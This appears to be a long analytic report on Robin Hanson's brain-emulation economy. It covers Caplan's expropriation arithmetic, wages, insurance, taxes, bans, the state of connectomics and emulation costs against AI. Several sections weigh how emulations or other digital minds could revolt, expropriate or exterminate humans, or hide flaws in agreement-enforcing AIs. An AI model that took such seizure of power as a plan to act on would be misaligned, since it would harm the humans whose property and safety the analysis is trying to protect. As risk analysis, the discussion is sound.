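The hopeful case doesn't apply to people who own only their ability to work. Hanson accepts this, writing in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (2016) that humans without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve. James Hughes, his opponent in *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), asked him to consider the future from the position of the billions who live on a few dollars a day. Hughes owned some mutual funds but still didn't trust the elites who would be in charge.

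Hanson suggested in 1994 that workers could trade part of their future wages for shares. A nurse might sell a tenth of her future wages for $100,000 of a mutual fund. If emulations later take her job, the buyer will have overpaid, but she keeps the fund. She would have to sell while most investors still expect nurses to earn wages. Hanson also complained that tax laws encourage people to put their savings into a single house. He expected some people who could have diversified to refuse, then demand that politicians fix their mistake.

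Hanson later proposed insurance against a sudden loss of jobs, such as a fall in the share of people in the labour force from over 35% to under 10% in less than ten years. In his proposal on Overcoming Bias, the insurer would hold stocks, bonds and property likely to keep their value whether or not this happened. A worker could buy a claim on those assets that pays out only if the job loss happens, and an investor who thinks the danger is remote could buy the claim that pays out if it doesn't. Hanson thinks now is a good time to set this up, because many people are worried about automation and most investors aren't.

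Neither scheme helps someone with no wages to sell and no savings to pay for insurance. Hughes wanted a basic income, and said he would also welcome mutual fund shares for everyone in rich and poor countries. Hanson answered that taking no position on such policies didn't mean he opposed them.

Such a policy would be very expensive at first but quickly become cheap. Paying eight billion humans $15,000 a year would cost $120 trillion, roughly what the world now produces in a year. After three doublings of the economy, which take four and a half years in Hanson's model, it would cost an eighth of world output. The people most at risk are therefore those who lose their wages before the economy has grown much.

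### Whether rich owners would be marginal

*The Age of Em* describes humans as marginalized, like foragers and subsistence farmers today. Caplan objected to the word at Econlib, writing that nobody would call foragers and farmers marginalized if they owned 90% of the industrial world's financial assets and housing, even if none of them ever ran a company. In a 2016 rejoinder there, he asked whether it makes sense to feel bad for General Motors' majority shareholders because they don't personally assemble cars.

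Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that he had taken the language from his audiences. Many people had complained that humans would no longer be at the centre of the action, even when they understood that humans could own most of the emulation economy for a while.

Caplan is right about the word as long as ownership brings control, but it might not. In a comment under Caplan's review, Hanson asked readers to consider how much control stockholders have over public firms today. General Motors' shareholders can vote against the board once a year. If the managers were emulations running at 1,000 times human speed, they would experience 1,000 years between annual meetings. A human shareholder who suspected them of stealing would need an emulated lawyer to follow the case, and would have to trust that lawyer.

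### Why emulations might leave humans alone

Hanson compares humans in an emulation economy to retirees. Today's workers could take retirees' savings, but they don't, partly because this would threaten the legal, financial and political system that everybody relies on, and partly because many retirees are their parents and friends. He thinks emulations may leave humans' property alone for the same reasons if they use the same courts and markets as humans and keep many social ties to them. He concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because workers expect to retire one day but emulations don't expect to become human.

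But emulations would also have retirees. An old emulation who can no longer compete for work could live on her savings by running slowly. A war or revolution among fast emulations would endanger her as much as it would a human. Hanson expects slow retirees to be humans' allies in keeping emulation society stable. Slate Star Codex compares them to AARP, the American lobby for older people, whose members have disproportionate political power.

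In his 1994 essay, he also argues that emulations might spare humans for fear of setting a precedent. He compares them to short people, who could kill all the tall people if they coordinated. They don't, partly because blond people might be next, with no clear stopping point, and partly because some of their best friends are tall.

However, a group can sometimes take another group's property without making everyone's property insecure. Henry VIII seized the English monasteries' land in the 1530s, but English property law survived, and the land's new owners had good reason to defend it. Emulations who seized the property of "biological humans" would be targeting an equally distinct group, and would know that they didn't belong to it.

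Precedent protects humans better when they are hard to separate from emulations. If a million humans and a million emulations hold shares in the same pension fund, anyone who empties it robs both groups. Family ties could also help, since an emulated judge might hesitate to take property from the human she was copied from. Giulio Prisco, who commented on the 2007 debate, doubted that societies would divide into pure humans and pure uploads. He expected people to move between bodies and computers and to merge with one another. Hanson's scenario rules out merging, but even without it, a human who spends half the year running as an emulation would be hard to assign to either group.

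### Integration, segregation and ownership

Hanson noted in 1994 that violence is more common between groups who live apart. Neighbouring countries fight wars, ethnic minorities rebel against governments run by other groups, and slaves revolt. He therefore advised people to let emulations live and work among them, and to let humans and emulations lend and sell through the same institutions. He advised against banishing emulations to space, the seas or the attic, taxing them especially heavily, or owning them.

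Hanson developed the idea on Overcoming Bias after asking his law and economics students what kind of robots they would like. Most wanted robots that were stupid, short-lived and easily killed. He then asked readers to imagine choosing a foreign country to retire in. They would want low prices, people they liked, and protection from theft and violence, rather than a stupid and sickly population. He concluded that a shared law matters more than shared values, provided that robots use the same law to keep the peace among themselves. A robot court that had to protect every robot's savings would then protect a human's savings as part of its ordinary work.

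One reader agreed about the law but added that it would have to stop anyone from seizing central power. This condition is essential because a dictator with an army of tested copies doesn't need courts to protect him from his neighbours, so he has much less to lose by taking humans' property.

Recent writers have made similar arguments about AI. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law puts humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and bring lawsuits. Guive argues in *The case for AI property rights* that this could help because an AI with wages and savings would risk losing them if it revolted, while one with no legal standing has nothing to lose. Guive grants that AIs with some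 goals would revolt whatever rights they had.

These arguments apply well to emulations, who already want property and safety. The arguments would be strongest early on, when humans still had skills, land and capital to trade. Once emulations could do everything better and owned most of the capital, they would gain little from trade with humans, and only the shared law would protect humans. Humans would therefore have a strong reason to grant emulations these rights early, while emulations still stood to gain from the bargain.

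David Brin, a science-fiction writer who also commented on the 2007 debate, would instead discuss rights for simulated minds only after they had helped to save the Earth and feed every real child. In Hanson's view, a revolt would be most likely during those years of unpaid service.

Hanson's later scenario fits poorly with his own advice. In *The Age of Em*, humans live far from the emulations' cities, which are hot, crowded and unsuitable for them. Differences in speed would separate the two groups further. They could still share a stock exchange, but friendships between humans and fast emulations probably couldn't last, so social ties would depend mostly on slow emulations.

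### Caplan's calculation

Caplan thinks none of this would protect humans for long, because emulations would live through millennia in a single human year. If each generation of emulations has only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humans, and about 100 generations pass in a year, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 39% (1 − 0.995^100), which Caplan gives as around 40%.

At a speed-up of 1,000, with a new generation every 25 subjective years, 40 generations pass in a calendar year, and the risk of expropriation in that year falls to 18%. But humans want to keep their property for longer than a year, and over 30 years the same calculation puts the risk at 99.8%. For humans to have a 90% chance of keeping their property for 30 years, expropriation would have to happen no more than about once every 285,000 subjective years, which is almost as long as our species has existed.

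The calculation also assumes that every generation runs the same risk, whatever happened before. Suppose instead that nobody knows how good the institutions are. There is a 50% chance that they are sound and the risk is zero, and a 50% chance that they are flawed and the risk is 1% per generation. The first generation's risk is still 0.5%, but the later results are very different:

| Calendar years | Generations | Constant risk of 0.5% | Institutions either sound or flawed |
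|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 40 | 18% | 17% |
| 2 | 80 | 33% | 28% |
| 10 | 400 | 87% | 49% |
| 30 | 1,200 | 99.8% | 50% |

In the last column, each peaceful generation is evidence that the institutions are sound, so the total risk never rises above 50%. Something like this seems more realistic than Caplan's assumption, because successive generations of emulations would have a lot in common. A judge in the fortieth generation might be a fresh copy of a judge from the first, with the same memories of a human childhood. If the original respected humans' property, the copy probably would too, unless her circumstances had changed.

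Circumstances could get worse for humans if their allies lost a war, or if someone found a way to alter minds that removed loyalty to old institutions. The constant-risk figures probably overstate the danger over 30 years, but no argument supports a risk close to zero.

Hanson did not dispute the arithmetic, but answered that "a reasonable hope" is different from "don't worry", and that he could say little about what would happen after the year or two he expects the age of emulations to last. Caplan replied that his argument implied humans were likely to be wiped out one year in, and asked what was wrong with it. After the two debated in public that October, Caplan reported at Econlib (2016) that Hanson had admitted to a 30% chance of emulations exterminating mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson commented on the post that he had meant to say at most 30%, and wasn't sure what he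 had said.

The correction matters because the 30% is an upper limit, not a best estimate. It is also the chance of extermination, whereas Caplan's 40% is the chance of expropriation, which humans might survive if somebody supported them. Even so, few people would accept a retirement plan if their chance of being killed in the first year could be as high as 30%.

### Wars and revolutions at digital speed

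Bostrom and Shulman generalize Caplan's point. If wars, revolutions and expropriations keep happening at their historical intervals, but measured in digital time, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them. If emulations ran 1,000 times faster than humans, a country that used to have one such upheaval per century would have one every 37 days, and a human who lived for 80 years would go through 800. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that human security requires an "ultra-stable peace" and social and economic protections.

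How often upheavals would happen depends on what causes them. Those caused by ambition, quarrels and succession crises would presumably keep pace with the emulations' subjective time. Those that follow economic change would be much less frequent, because the economy would speed up far less than thinking would. If upheavals came with each doubling of the economy, and doublings took 18 months instead of 15 years, humans would face ten times as many as they do now, which would be frightening but far fewer than 800.

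Conquest could also become more profitable. Bostrom and Shulman point out that an attacker who hacks into a country of digital minds can replace its population and keep its computers running, whereas massacring a human population destroys the country's workforce. Humans who owned shares in those computers might survive the attack but lose their property.

### Taxes and payments to humans

Hanson preferred to tax emulations and compensate the people who lose out, rather than ban emulations, but he warned that political systems often fail to find such deals, partly because those people are hard to identify.

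Giving 240 million humans $15,000 each per year would cost $3.6 trillion annually. If eight billion emulations covered this, each would pay $450 in tax, about a fifth of the $2,230 wage in the earlier example. Hanson acknowledges in a footnote to his essay that, if each copy is counted separately, this taxes the poor to pay the relatively rich. In 2007 he called such a transfer unfortunate but perhaps politically necessary.

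Hanson and Hughes also argued over who counts as poor. Hanson thought governments should take humans' higher living costs into account, but much less if those humans had turned down the chance to become emulations, which cost less to support. Hughes partly agreed, and compared humans who had done so to people who refuse a cure for a disability and then ask for special help. But he worried about describing everyone who stayed biological as undeserving. He was right to worry, because someone who refuses a destructive scan may believe that it would kill them.

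A tax on property would avoid some of these problems. Rich humans and rich copy families would pay it at the same rate, and it would take less from emulations who own almost nothing. It also wouldn't single out emulations in the way Hanson warned against. But it would require humans with a lot of property to support humans with none.

### Bans, caps and rival states

Governments could try to limit the number of emulations so that humans stayed in charge. Hughes regarded Hanson's scenario as an existential threat and wanted strong regulation to slow it down if the economy began doubling every couple of weeks. Hanson expected a ban in one country to delay the change until another country allowed it. A cap would need global governance for the same reasons that a minimum wage would, and Hanson thought some people might copy emulations secretly even then.

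Shulman's warning that countries that ban superorganisms would fall behind applies to emulations in general. Suppose two countries start with equal economies. One bans emulations and keeps growing at 4.3% a year, while the other allows them and its economy doubles every 18 months. After three years the second economy is three and a half times as large as the first, and after six years more than 12 times. Bostrom and Shulman add that a society with access to resources in space could dwarf those without it, and that coercion becomes easy once one side has overwhelming military superiority. A race to grow might therefore be more likely than an early attack.

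A ban is more likely to work if most of the world joins it. If the countries that ban emulations start with 95% of the world economy, a single holdout with the other 5% would need about seven years to catch up. The coalition could use that time to cut off the holdout's supply of computer chips or to negotiate. A coalition that included every maker of advanced chips could probably sustain the ban for longer. A ban by one country, even a large one, would mostly determine where the emulations lived and who owned shares in them.

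### What delay would do

Hanson also argued in 1994 that delay would make inequality worse. If politics held up scanning while computers kept improving, the first emulations would arrive when copies were very cheap. With computer prices halving every two years, a ten-year delay would cut the price of a $4,000 machine to $125. Someone with $4 million could then run 32,000 copies of the first successful emulation instead of 1,000. Billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every kind of job before equally able people could be scanned. The change would also be more sudden, which he thought would make war and unrest more likely.

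Hanson's argument is reasonable, but it concerns inequality among people who want to be copied. For humans who would lose their wages, the more important inequality is between those who own property and those who don't. A government could use a ten-year delay to give everyone shares, set up insurance and write laws to protect humans and emulations. If it did none of this, Hanson's argument would apply and the delay would achieve very little. His argument also assumes that computers keep getting cheaper during the delay, so it is much weaker against a policy that slows the production of computers as well.

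### Leaving humans one part in ten thousand

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise for a world shared with "super-beneficiaries", their term for beings who get far more well-being out of the same resources than humans do. Emulations might qualify just by being cheap to run. They compare three ways of dividing resources:

- **Policy A:** humans get 100%.
- **Policy B:** super-beneficiaries get 100%.
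- **Policy C:** super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

Suppose all resources could go to humans (A), all could go to digital minds that gain more well-being from them (B), or 99.99% could go to those digital minds and 0.01% to humans (C). Someone who cares only about total well-being would consider C about 99.99% as good as B. An ordinary human might consider C more than 90% as good as A, because the total would be so large that even a tiny share would make humans extremely rich. People who don't know which side will prevail, or which moral theory is right, therefore have good reason to agree on C in advance.

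A share of 0.01% of today's world output would give each human about $1.50 a year. For that share to provide $15,000 each, the economy would have to grow 10,000-fold, which would take about 20 years if output doubled every 18 months. The compromise is a sensible plan for dividing the resources of space in the distant future, but humans would need a much larger share during the first two decades.

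Bostrom and Shulman suggest several minimum shares in their *Propositions*. The least demanding would guarantee everyone a fantastically good life, and a stronger one would give each person at least a quadrillionth of all accessible resources. For eight billion people, that adds up to 0.0008%, well within the 0.01% that Policy C gives existing humanity. The most demanding would let existing humanity control a significant fraction, such as 10%, which is 1,000 times Policy C's share.

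Shulman and Bostrom say the greater challenge is to make such an arrangement last. Humans may have to agree to it while they are still powerful and then rely on it after they have lost that power. By then digital minds might hold most of the votes and could rewrite the property laws.

Owning only 0.01% of all wealth would give humans some protection. If all digital minds acted together, seizing that share would make them only 0.01% richer, which is hardly worth a fight. But a faction that owned 0.1% of all wealth could become 10% richer by seizing it. Somebody must therefore defend the compromise against small groups as well as against the majority.

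In Overcoming Bias' *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson argues that contracts in which older generations pay younger ones to preserve specific loyalties would be easier and safer than trying to control the values of every future mind. Humans could, for instance, pay emulations a yearly dividend for as long as the courts upheld human property. But the emulations could realise that they would gain more by taking the whole fund, so this arrangement too depends on them already respecting the law.

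Bostrom and Shulman also discuss "treaty bots", AIs that permanently enforce an agreement. Exact copies of a mind committed to minority rights could keep protecting those rights as long as someone ran them. The two sides might build such an enforcer together, but the more skilled side could hide a flaw that the other couldn't find. To prevent this, the less skilled side could design it and let the other inspect it. Humans might not be able to design a capable enough enforcer, but with emulations they could instead scan people they already trusted.

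Shulman and Bostrom go further and suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who live well and want to preserve the arrangement, including when they design their successors. They compare the protection of humans to society's willingness to support the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. They also ask whether it is wrong to choose new minds' preferences so that those minds will consent. Many people would object to engineering children this way, but a programmer has to give a designed AI some preferences and might be able to avoid conflicts among them.

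Neither reply works well for emulations. An emulation already has the preferences of the person who was scanned, so leaving them alone is always an option. It also has a whole human personality, so an added loyalty to humans could conflict with its older wishes. It would be more defensible to choose people who already cared about keeping such agreements, copy them widely and treat them well. To guard against later changes, Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved state of a mind examine the effects of any alteration and veto it. For example, if an emulated judge had sworn to protect human property, a copy of her saved on the day of the oath could be restored to decide whether she was still fit to serve.

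## What changes if artificial intelligence comes first

This report has so far assumed that the emulated lawyer competes only with humans and other emulations. Hanson assumed that when emulations arrived, other AI would be less than halfway to human-level ability, so a firm that wanted a contract drafted without a human would have to use an emulation. Emulations' growth in numbers, the wealth of copy families and much of their political influence depend on a long period in which human-type minds are the best workers available. If AI can already do the lawyer's job when scanning becomes available, her firm has little reason to pay for the scan.

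The assumption was based on two forecasts. In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson expected all three technologies that emulation needs to be ready within roughly a century. According to the online guide *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, he expected human-level AI to take a long time, perhaps more than a century. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said it was too early to put much effort into the risks of AI because people would know more about the problem later.

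AI has progressed much faster than that. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quotes the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote in September 2026 that he didn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again, though he still does physical chores such as unloading his dishwasher. There is no agreed scale for "halfway", and proofs are easier to check than most work, but it is hard to place systems that can replace a leading theorist below the midpoint.

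### How far brain emulation has got

Emulation has advanced too, but it started much further behind. Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work into mapping a brain's wiring, recording its activity while the animal is alive, and simulating it on a computer. They estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on these goals. The table shows the state of the field as they described it in 2025.

| Animal | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded | Behaviour simulated |
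|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | Whole nervous system, about ten times | About half the neurons | Basic movement |
| Fruit fly | Whole adult brain | Tens of thousands of neurons | Feeding and grooming |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain imaged, checking under way | About 80% of the brain | A few circuits, such as eye control |
| Mouse | 1 cubic millimetre, about 0.2% | About a million neurons, or 1% | Pieces of cortex only |
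| Human | 1 cubic millimetre, under a millionth | Tiny areas, in patients | None, though simplified networks reach human size |

In the human sample, software identified about 16,000 cells, and people have fully checked 104 of them.

In September 2026, Google and the Janelia research campus published a larger map of a fly's wiring, covering a male's brain and nerve cord, the insect's version of a spinal cord. It has more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections and is the largest brain map yet by number of neurons, according to *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026). A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about 500,000 times as many, and Januszewski and Jain describe modelling one as still out of reach.

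Mapping neurons has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost per neuron at about $16,500 for the first roundworm map and about $100 for recent zebrafish work. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain, with roughly 70 million neurons, would cost $7 billion, and mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Mammals' neurons are larger and more tangled than a young fish's, so mapping them with today's methods would probably cost more than $100 each.

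The main shortage is data. One graphics chip can simulate an insect's whole nervous system, but modellers can't work out from a wiring map how strongly each cell affects the next. Ideally, researchers would record a living brain and then map the same brain after death. Very few datasets include both, though Google has released an early one for a single zebrafish. Several models often fit passive recordings equally well, so researchers would have to switch individual cells on and off to find out which is right. They may never be able to record every neuron in a large brain, so Zanichelli and colleagues want them to learn in small animals how structure determines function, then apply those rules to mammals.

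Learning is probably the hardest part. Neuroscientists have good equations for how a cell responds over milliseconds, but they know much less about how connections between cells change over hours and days. Without those changes, an emulated lawyer might be able to finish a sentence but not remember the client's name the next morning. If her builders got the rules for those changes slightly wrong, she might have the original's memories but a different temper, like someone who had taken an untested drug for a long time.

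### The virtual fly

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected a simulated fly brain to a simulated body. Its chief executive, Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, claimed 91% behaviour accuracy for a model built from little more than the wiring and a very simple equation for each cell. Two days later the company published a more careful account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which describes a loop of four steps:

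1. Something happens in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, and the program activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. A brain model with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections calculates the response.
3. The program reads a few of the neurons that carry signals from brain to body, and turns them into commands such as "turn" or "groom".
4. The body moves, which changes what it senses.

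The loop repeats every 15 milliseconds of simulated time. In Eon's video, the fly walks towards food, stops to clean off imaginary dust, and eats.

For walking, the brain model supplied only speed and direction. Separate controllers, trained to imitate a real fly's gait, moved the legs. Eon Systems compares this to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel and pedals. More than 1,000 neurons run from a fly's brain to its body, but the model used only a handful, and the team manually set how strongly each affected movement. The visual system ran but made little difference to behaviour. Hormones, learning and internal states such as hunger were largely missing, so the simulated fly would have reacted to sugar in much the same way whether it was starving or full.

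*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* rejects Eon's headline claim to have uploaded a fly, and Eon's own list of limitations mostly supports this. The feeding and grooming responses do come from a real fly's wiring, which is impressive. But the leg movements are a simulation in the sense explained at the beginning of this report, because they reproduce a fly's gait without reproducing what causes it. It is also impossible to check whether the model retains anything the original fly learned, because nobody knows what that fly had learned.

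Later maps could improve on this. Eon wants to add the nerve cord, which the September map includes. The rest of the body may matter as well. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a June 2026 map of the fly's whole nervous system, in which many local circuits coordinate behaviour. A contract lawyer's work depends less on movement than a fly's behaviour does, but her body still affects her mood and attention.

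### How long a human might take

Human brains are also much larger than the samples microscopes now image. One method, expansion microscopy, swells tissue in a gel so that its finest details are visible under an ordinary light microscope. A recent version took six and a half hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that rate, a single microscope would need about 900,000 years to image a human brain, which is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. If engineers could combine the method with the fastest existing optics, which so far work only at coarser resolution, imaging a brain would take about 16,000 years with one microscope, or one year with 16,000.

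AI can remove other delays. For the human sample, experts needed about three and a half hours per neuron to correct the software's mistakes. At that rate, correcting a whole brain would take 150 million people a year of full-time work. Better AI could do nearly all of this correction. It could also design experiments and search for the missing rules of learning, but it couldn't make neurons mature in a dish overnight or make a gel set instantly.

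Some steps also have to wait for others. Researchers would have to build a working model of how cells change, then run tests on whole mouse brains, and only then scan a human brain. The scan destroys the brain, so they can't go back to measure a molecule they missed. Even with AI that was better than people at all the research, someone would have to buy the microscopes, and finishing in six months would require almost everything to work the first time. More than a year seems likelier.

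Emulation will therefore probably arrive after AI that can do most mental work, though perhaps not long after. Work on emulation could help AI arrive first. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems would mostly give AI developers useful ideas. The online guide also predicts that people will build AI on the brain's principles before they can copy a particular brain exactly. These arguments were stronger when AI developers seemed to need help from neuroscience, but developers have since made rapid progress with very little of it.

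### What one emulation would cost to run

The wage examples in this report assumed hardware and running costs of $2,000 a year, but today's costs would be far higher. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. At that rate, a human brain's 86 billion neurons would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes. One of the largest graphics chips holds 288 gigabytes, so an emulation would need 4,500 to 9,000 of them for memory alone.

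If each chip rents for $4 an hour, an invented but plausible figure, the emulated lawyer costs $18,000 to $36,000 an hour at human speed. A human lawyer who earns $150,000 a year costs about $75 an hour. If computer prices halve every two years, as in Hanson's growth model, the emulation would match the human's cost in 16 to 18 years and fall to $2,000 a year by about 2060. Special-purpose chips or simpler cell models could make these dates earlier. They would be later if a faithful emulation needs more biological detail.

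Speed is a problem too. A detailed brain model may have to update its cells every tenth of a millisecond. At a speed-up of 1,000, each update would have to finish in a tenth of a microsecond. Light travels only 30 metres in that time. Signals between distant parts of a brain take milliseconds, so the chips needn't all exchange messages at every update. Even so, present hardware looks more likely to reach a few times human speed than 1,000 times. Hanson's fast emulations would need a different kind of computer, and the first emulations might have no speed advantage worth paying for.

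### When AI sets the price

Suppose hardware eventually becomes cheap enough for the lawyer to run on $2,000 a year. If AI can do the same legal work for $200, the most she can charge is:

$200 + whatever clients will pay extra because she does it

The earlier wage formula now gives only the lowest pay she can survive on. If clients would pay an extra $100 for her work, she earns $300, $1,700 short of the $2,000 she needs. No lender would finance a copy of her. A free emulation without savings would stop running, and the owner of an emulation would make more money running AI on the same computer.

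Cheaper hardware wouldn't close the cost gap between the emulation and the AI, because both run on the same kind of machine. If computing became ten times cheaper, she would need $200 a year, but the AI would need only $20. To compete, her builders would have to reduce the computing she needs for each hour of thought.

They might train a smaller program to imitate her. This could work well for the next few seconds of a conversation, but reproducing how her opinions change over ten years would be much harder. A program that copied only her outward behaviour would be closer to the chatbot trained on her emails than to an emulation. Training the smaller program could also require running the full emulation for a long time, at full cost and perhaps against her wishes.

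Trade gives everyone something to do, because even if AI is better at every task, it is profitable to leave people the tasks where its lead is smallest. But this doesn't guarantee a living wage. If an emulated lawyer's best remaining job pays $300 and she costs $2,000 to run, her computer is worth more to someone running AI.

### Hanson's case for emulations alongside AI

In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson points out that old technologies often survive for a long time beside better ones. People still walk, build with wood and wear wool. Old technologies last longest when the new one's advantage varies a lot from use to use, and mental work is extremely varied. He thought computers were gaining on humans mainly because their hardware kept improving while brains stayed the same. Once emulations could use that hardware too, he expected them to take back many jobs that humans had lost to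 software.

He also expected brains to remain better at some tasks. In his account, evolution has integrated a brain's abilities unusually well, whereas programmers build software from separate parts, which is quicker but produces systems that decay sooner. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* makes a related argument. When machines are very unlike humans, humans and machines can each be better at many jobs, but emulations are so like humans that they would probably beat them at nearly everything. On this view, emulations could also remain better at many jobs than AI that is very unlike them.

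Hanson's argument is weak in the step about hardware, because two programs can run on the same chips and still need very different amounts of computing. It also assumed that AI would improve through many separate tools, each good at a few things. He called it "pretty crazy" to expect one team to find a few insights that quickly produced a system better at almost everything. No single team has done that, but the same general AI models now draft contracts, write programs and prove theorems. Their advantage probably varies less from task to task than he expected.

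After making this argument, Hanson raised his estimate of the chance that the book would be a useful guide to 80%, from the low figures he had given in it. He thought the scenario would still be fairly relevant even if emulations earned only 10% of world income soon after they appeared. Relaxing the original assumption this way is sensible, but the cost figures make even 10% look unlikely if AI arrives first.

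According to the online guide, Hanson still expected in 2024 that emulations would arrive before other forms of cheap human-level AI. He was less confident in a later interview, Info-Tech Research Group's *Robin Hanson*, recorded about ten years after the book. He said he had come to fear, and maybe even expect, that emulations would be delayed longer than he had hoped, but he still saw a "substantial chance" that they would be the first human-level AI. He also argued that the book would be worth writing even if the future it describes had only a 1% chance, because if 100 books about the future are worth writing, one of them can cover a future that unlikely.

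Hanson has changed his economic argument less than his predicted dates. In *AI is Acceleration*, from February 2026, he wrote that recent events hadn't taught people much more about AI's social impact. He expects human wages to fall to what AI needs to subsist once AI can replace almost all human labour, and he expects the same of emulations. This argument seems sound, because copying workers lowers wages whether the copied worker began as a brain or as a program. But if AI comes first, its owners collect the returns he expected families of emulation copies to earn.

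### What could still give emulations weight

A rich emulation doesn't have to work. Suppose a billionaire dies in the scan and the law lets the emulation inherit. At the chip rents above, running her all year at human speed would cost $160 million to $320 million, so at a 5% return she would need a fortune of roughly $3 billion to $6 billion. If she were paused, storing her 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes at $20 per terabyte a month would cost only $310,000 to $620,000 a year, which the return on about $6 million to $12 million would cover. The first emulations might therefore be a few very rich people who stay paused most of the time until computers get cheaper.

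Legal personhood could help emulations that need a job. If the law required a trustee or company director to be a person, and counted emulations but not AI as persons, clients would have to hire a human or an emulation. But the first emulations would lose this work to biological humans, who would cost less at a few hundred dollars an hour, and would lose other work to AI. Their position would improve once running an emulation cost less than hiring a human, unless lawmakers had by then given AI the same status.

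Some people might also trust an emulation more than an AI because they knew the original person. A government could, for example, copy a respected judge many times and have the copies supervise its AI systems. Their values would at least have begun as those of a known human. But a small error in the emulation could change the judge's character, and nobody knows how even a perfect copy would behave after being duplicated 1,000 times and given unusual power. Developers can also examine and retrain an AI more freely than anyone could, or should, examine and alter an emulated person. Human judges with AI assistants would cost less, so emulations would have to be much better supervisors to justify the expense.

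AI could bring emulations sooner by speeding up the research, but they would then enter a job market that AI already dominated. Emulations would have a better chance of competing if governments agreed to stop AI short of replacing most human work while allowing emulation research to continue. Human-type minds could then once more be the best workers available. The agreement would have to last until an emulation had been built and was cheap to run, which might take decades at the prices above.

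### Outsourcing a mind piece by piece

Competition could also change what an emulation is. In Bostrom's 2004 scenario "The Mindless Outsourcers", researchers learn to isolate the parts of an uploaded mind that do particular jobs, such as arithmetic or language, and connect them to parts of other minds. Parts built to a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more. An upload who needs to do her accounts rents an arithmetic module instead of keeping her own. Later she rents one for language, and then one that examines her goals and manages her life. Uploads who prefer to do everything themselves gradually lose out to more efficient rivals.

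Bostrom feared that the networks of modules replacing biological humans might contain nobody who was conscious. He didn't object to the replacement itself. Most people value a company only for what it does for the people in it, and see nothing wrong with deleting a piece of computer code. In his view, a society made up only of such things would be uninhabited, however rich and technologically advanced it was.

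He didn't claim that this would happen. Bundles about the size of a human mind could remain the most efficient if an arithmetic module had to fit a particular language module and both had to fit whatever makes the decisions. The scenario also couldn't happen for as long as Hanson was right to assume that nobody can usefully take an emulation apart.

AI provides modules for particular mental tasks without anyone having to extract them from a brain. An emulated lawyer could rent AI to research a case, then to draft a contract, and eventually to decide which clauses to give up. A human lawyer could do the same, but the emulation also has to pay for the computer that runs the rest of her mind. If clients want only the contract, that computer is an expense her competitors don't have.

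In Bostrom's second scenario, the workers are still conscious, but their lives contain nothing except drudgery. He considered whether humour, art and play might survive as signals of ability that are hard to fake, like a peacock's tail, but found several reasons to doubt it. One reason, in the case of emulations, is that an employer who can test a saved copy directly doesn't need such signals.

Both scenarios put the most pressure on minds that have to work to support themselves. An emulation who owned her hardware could keep doing her own arithmetic and telling jokes for as long as the law protected her property.
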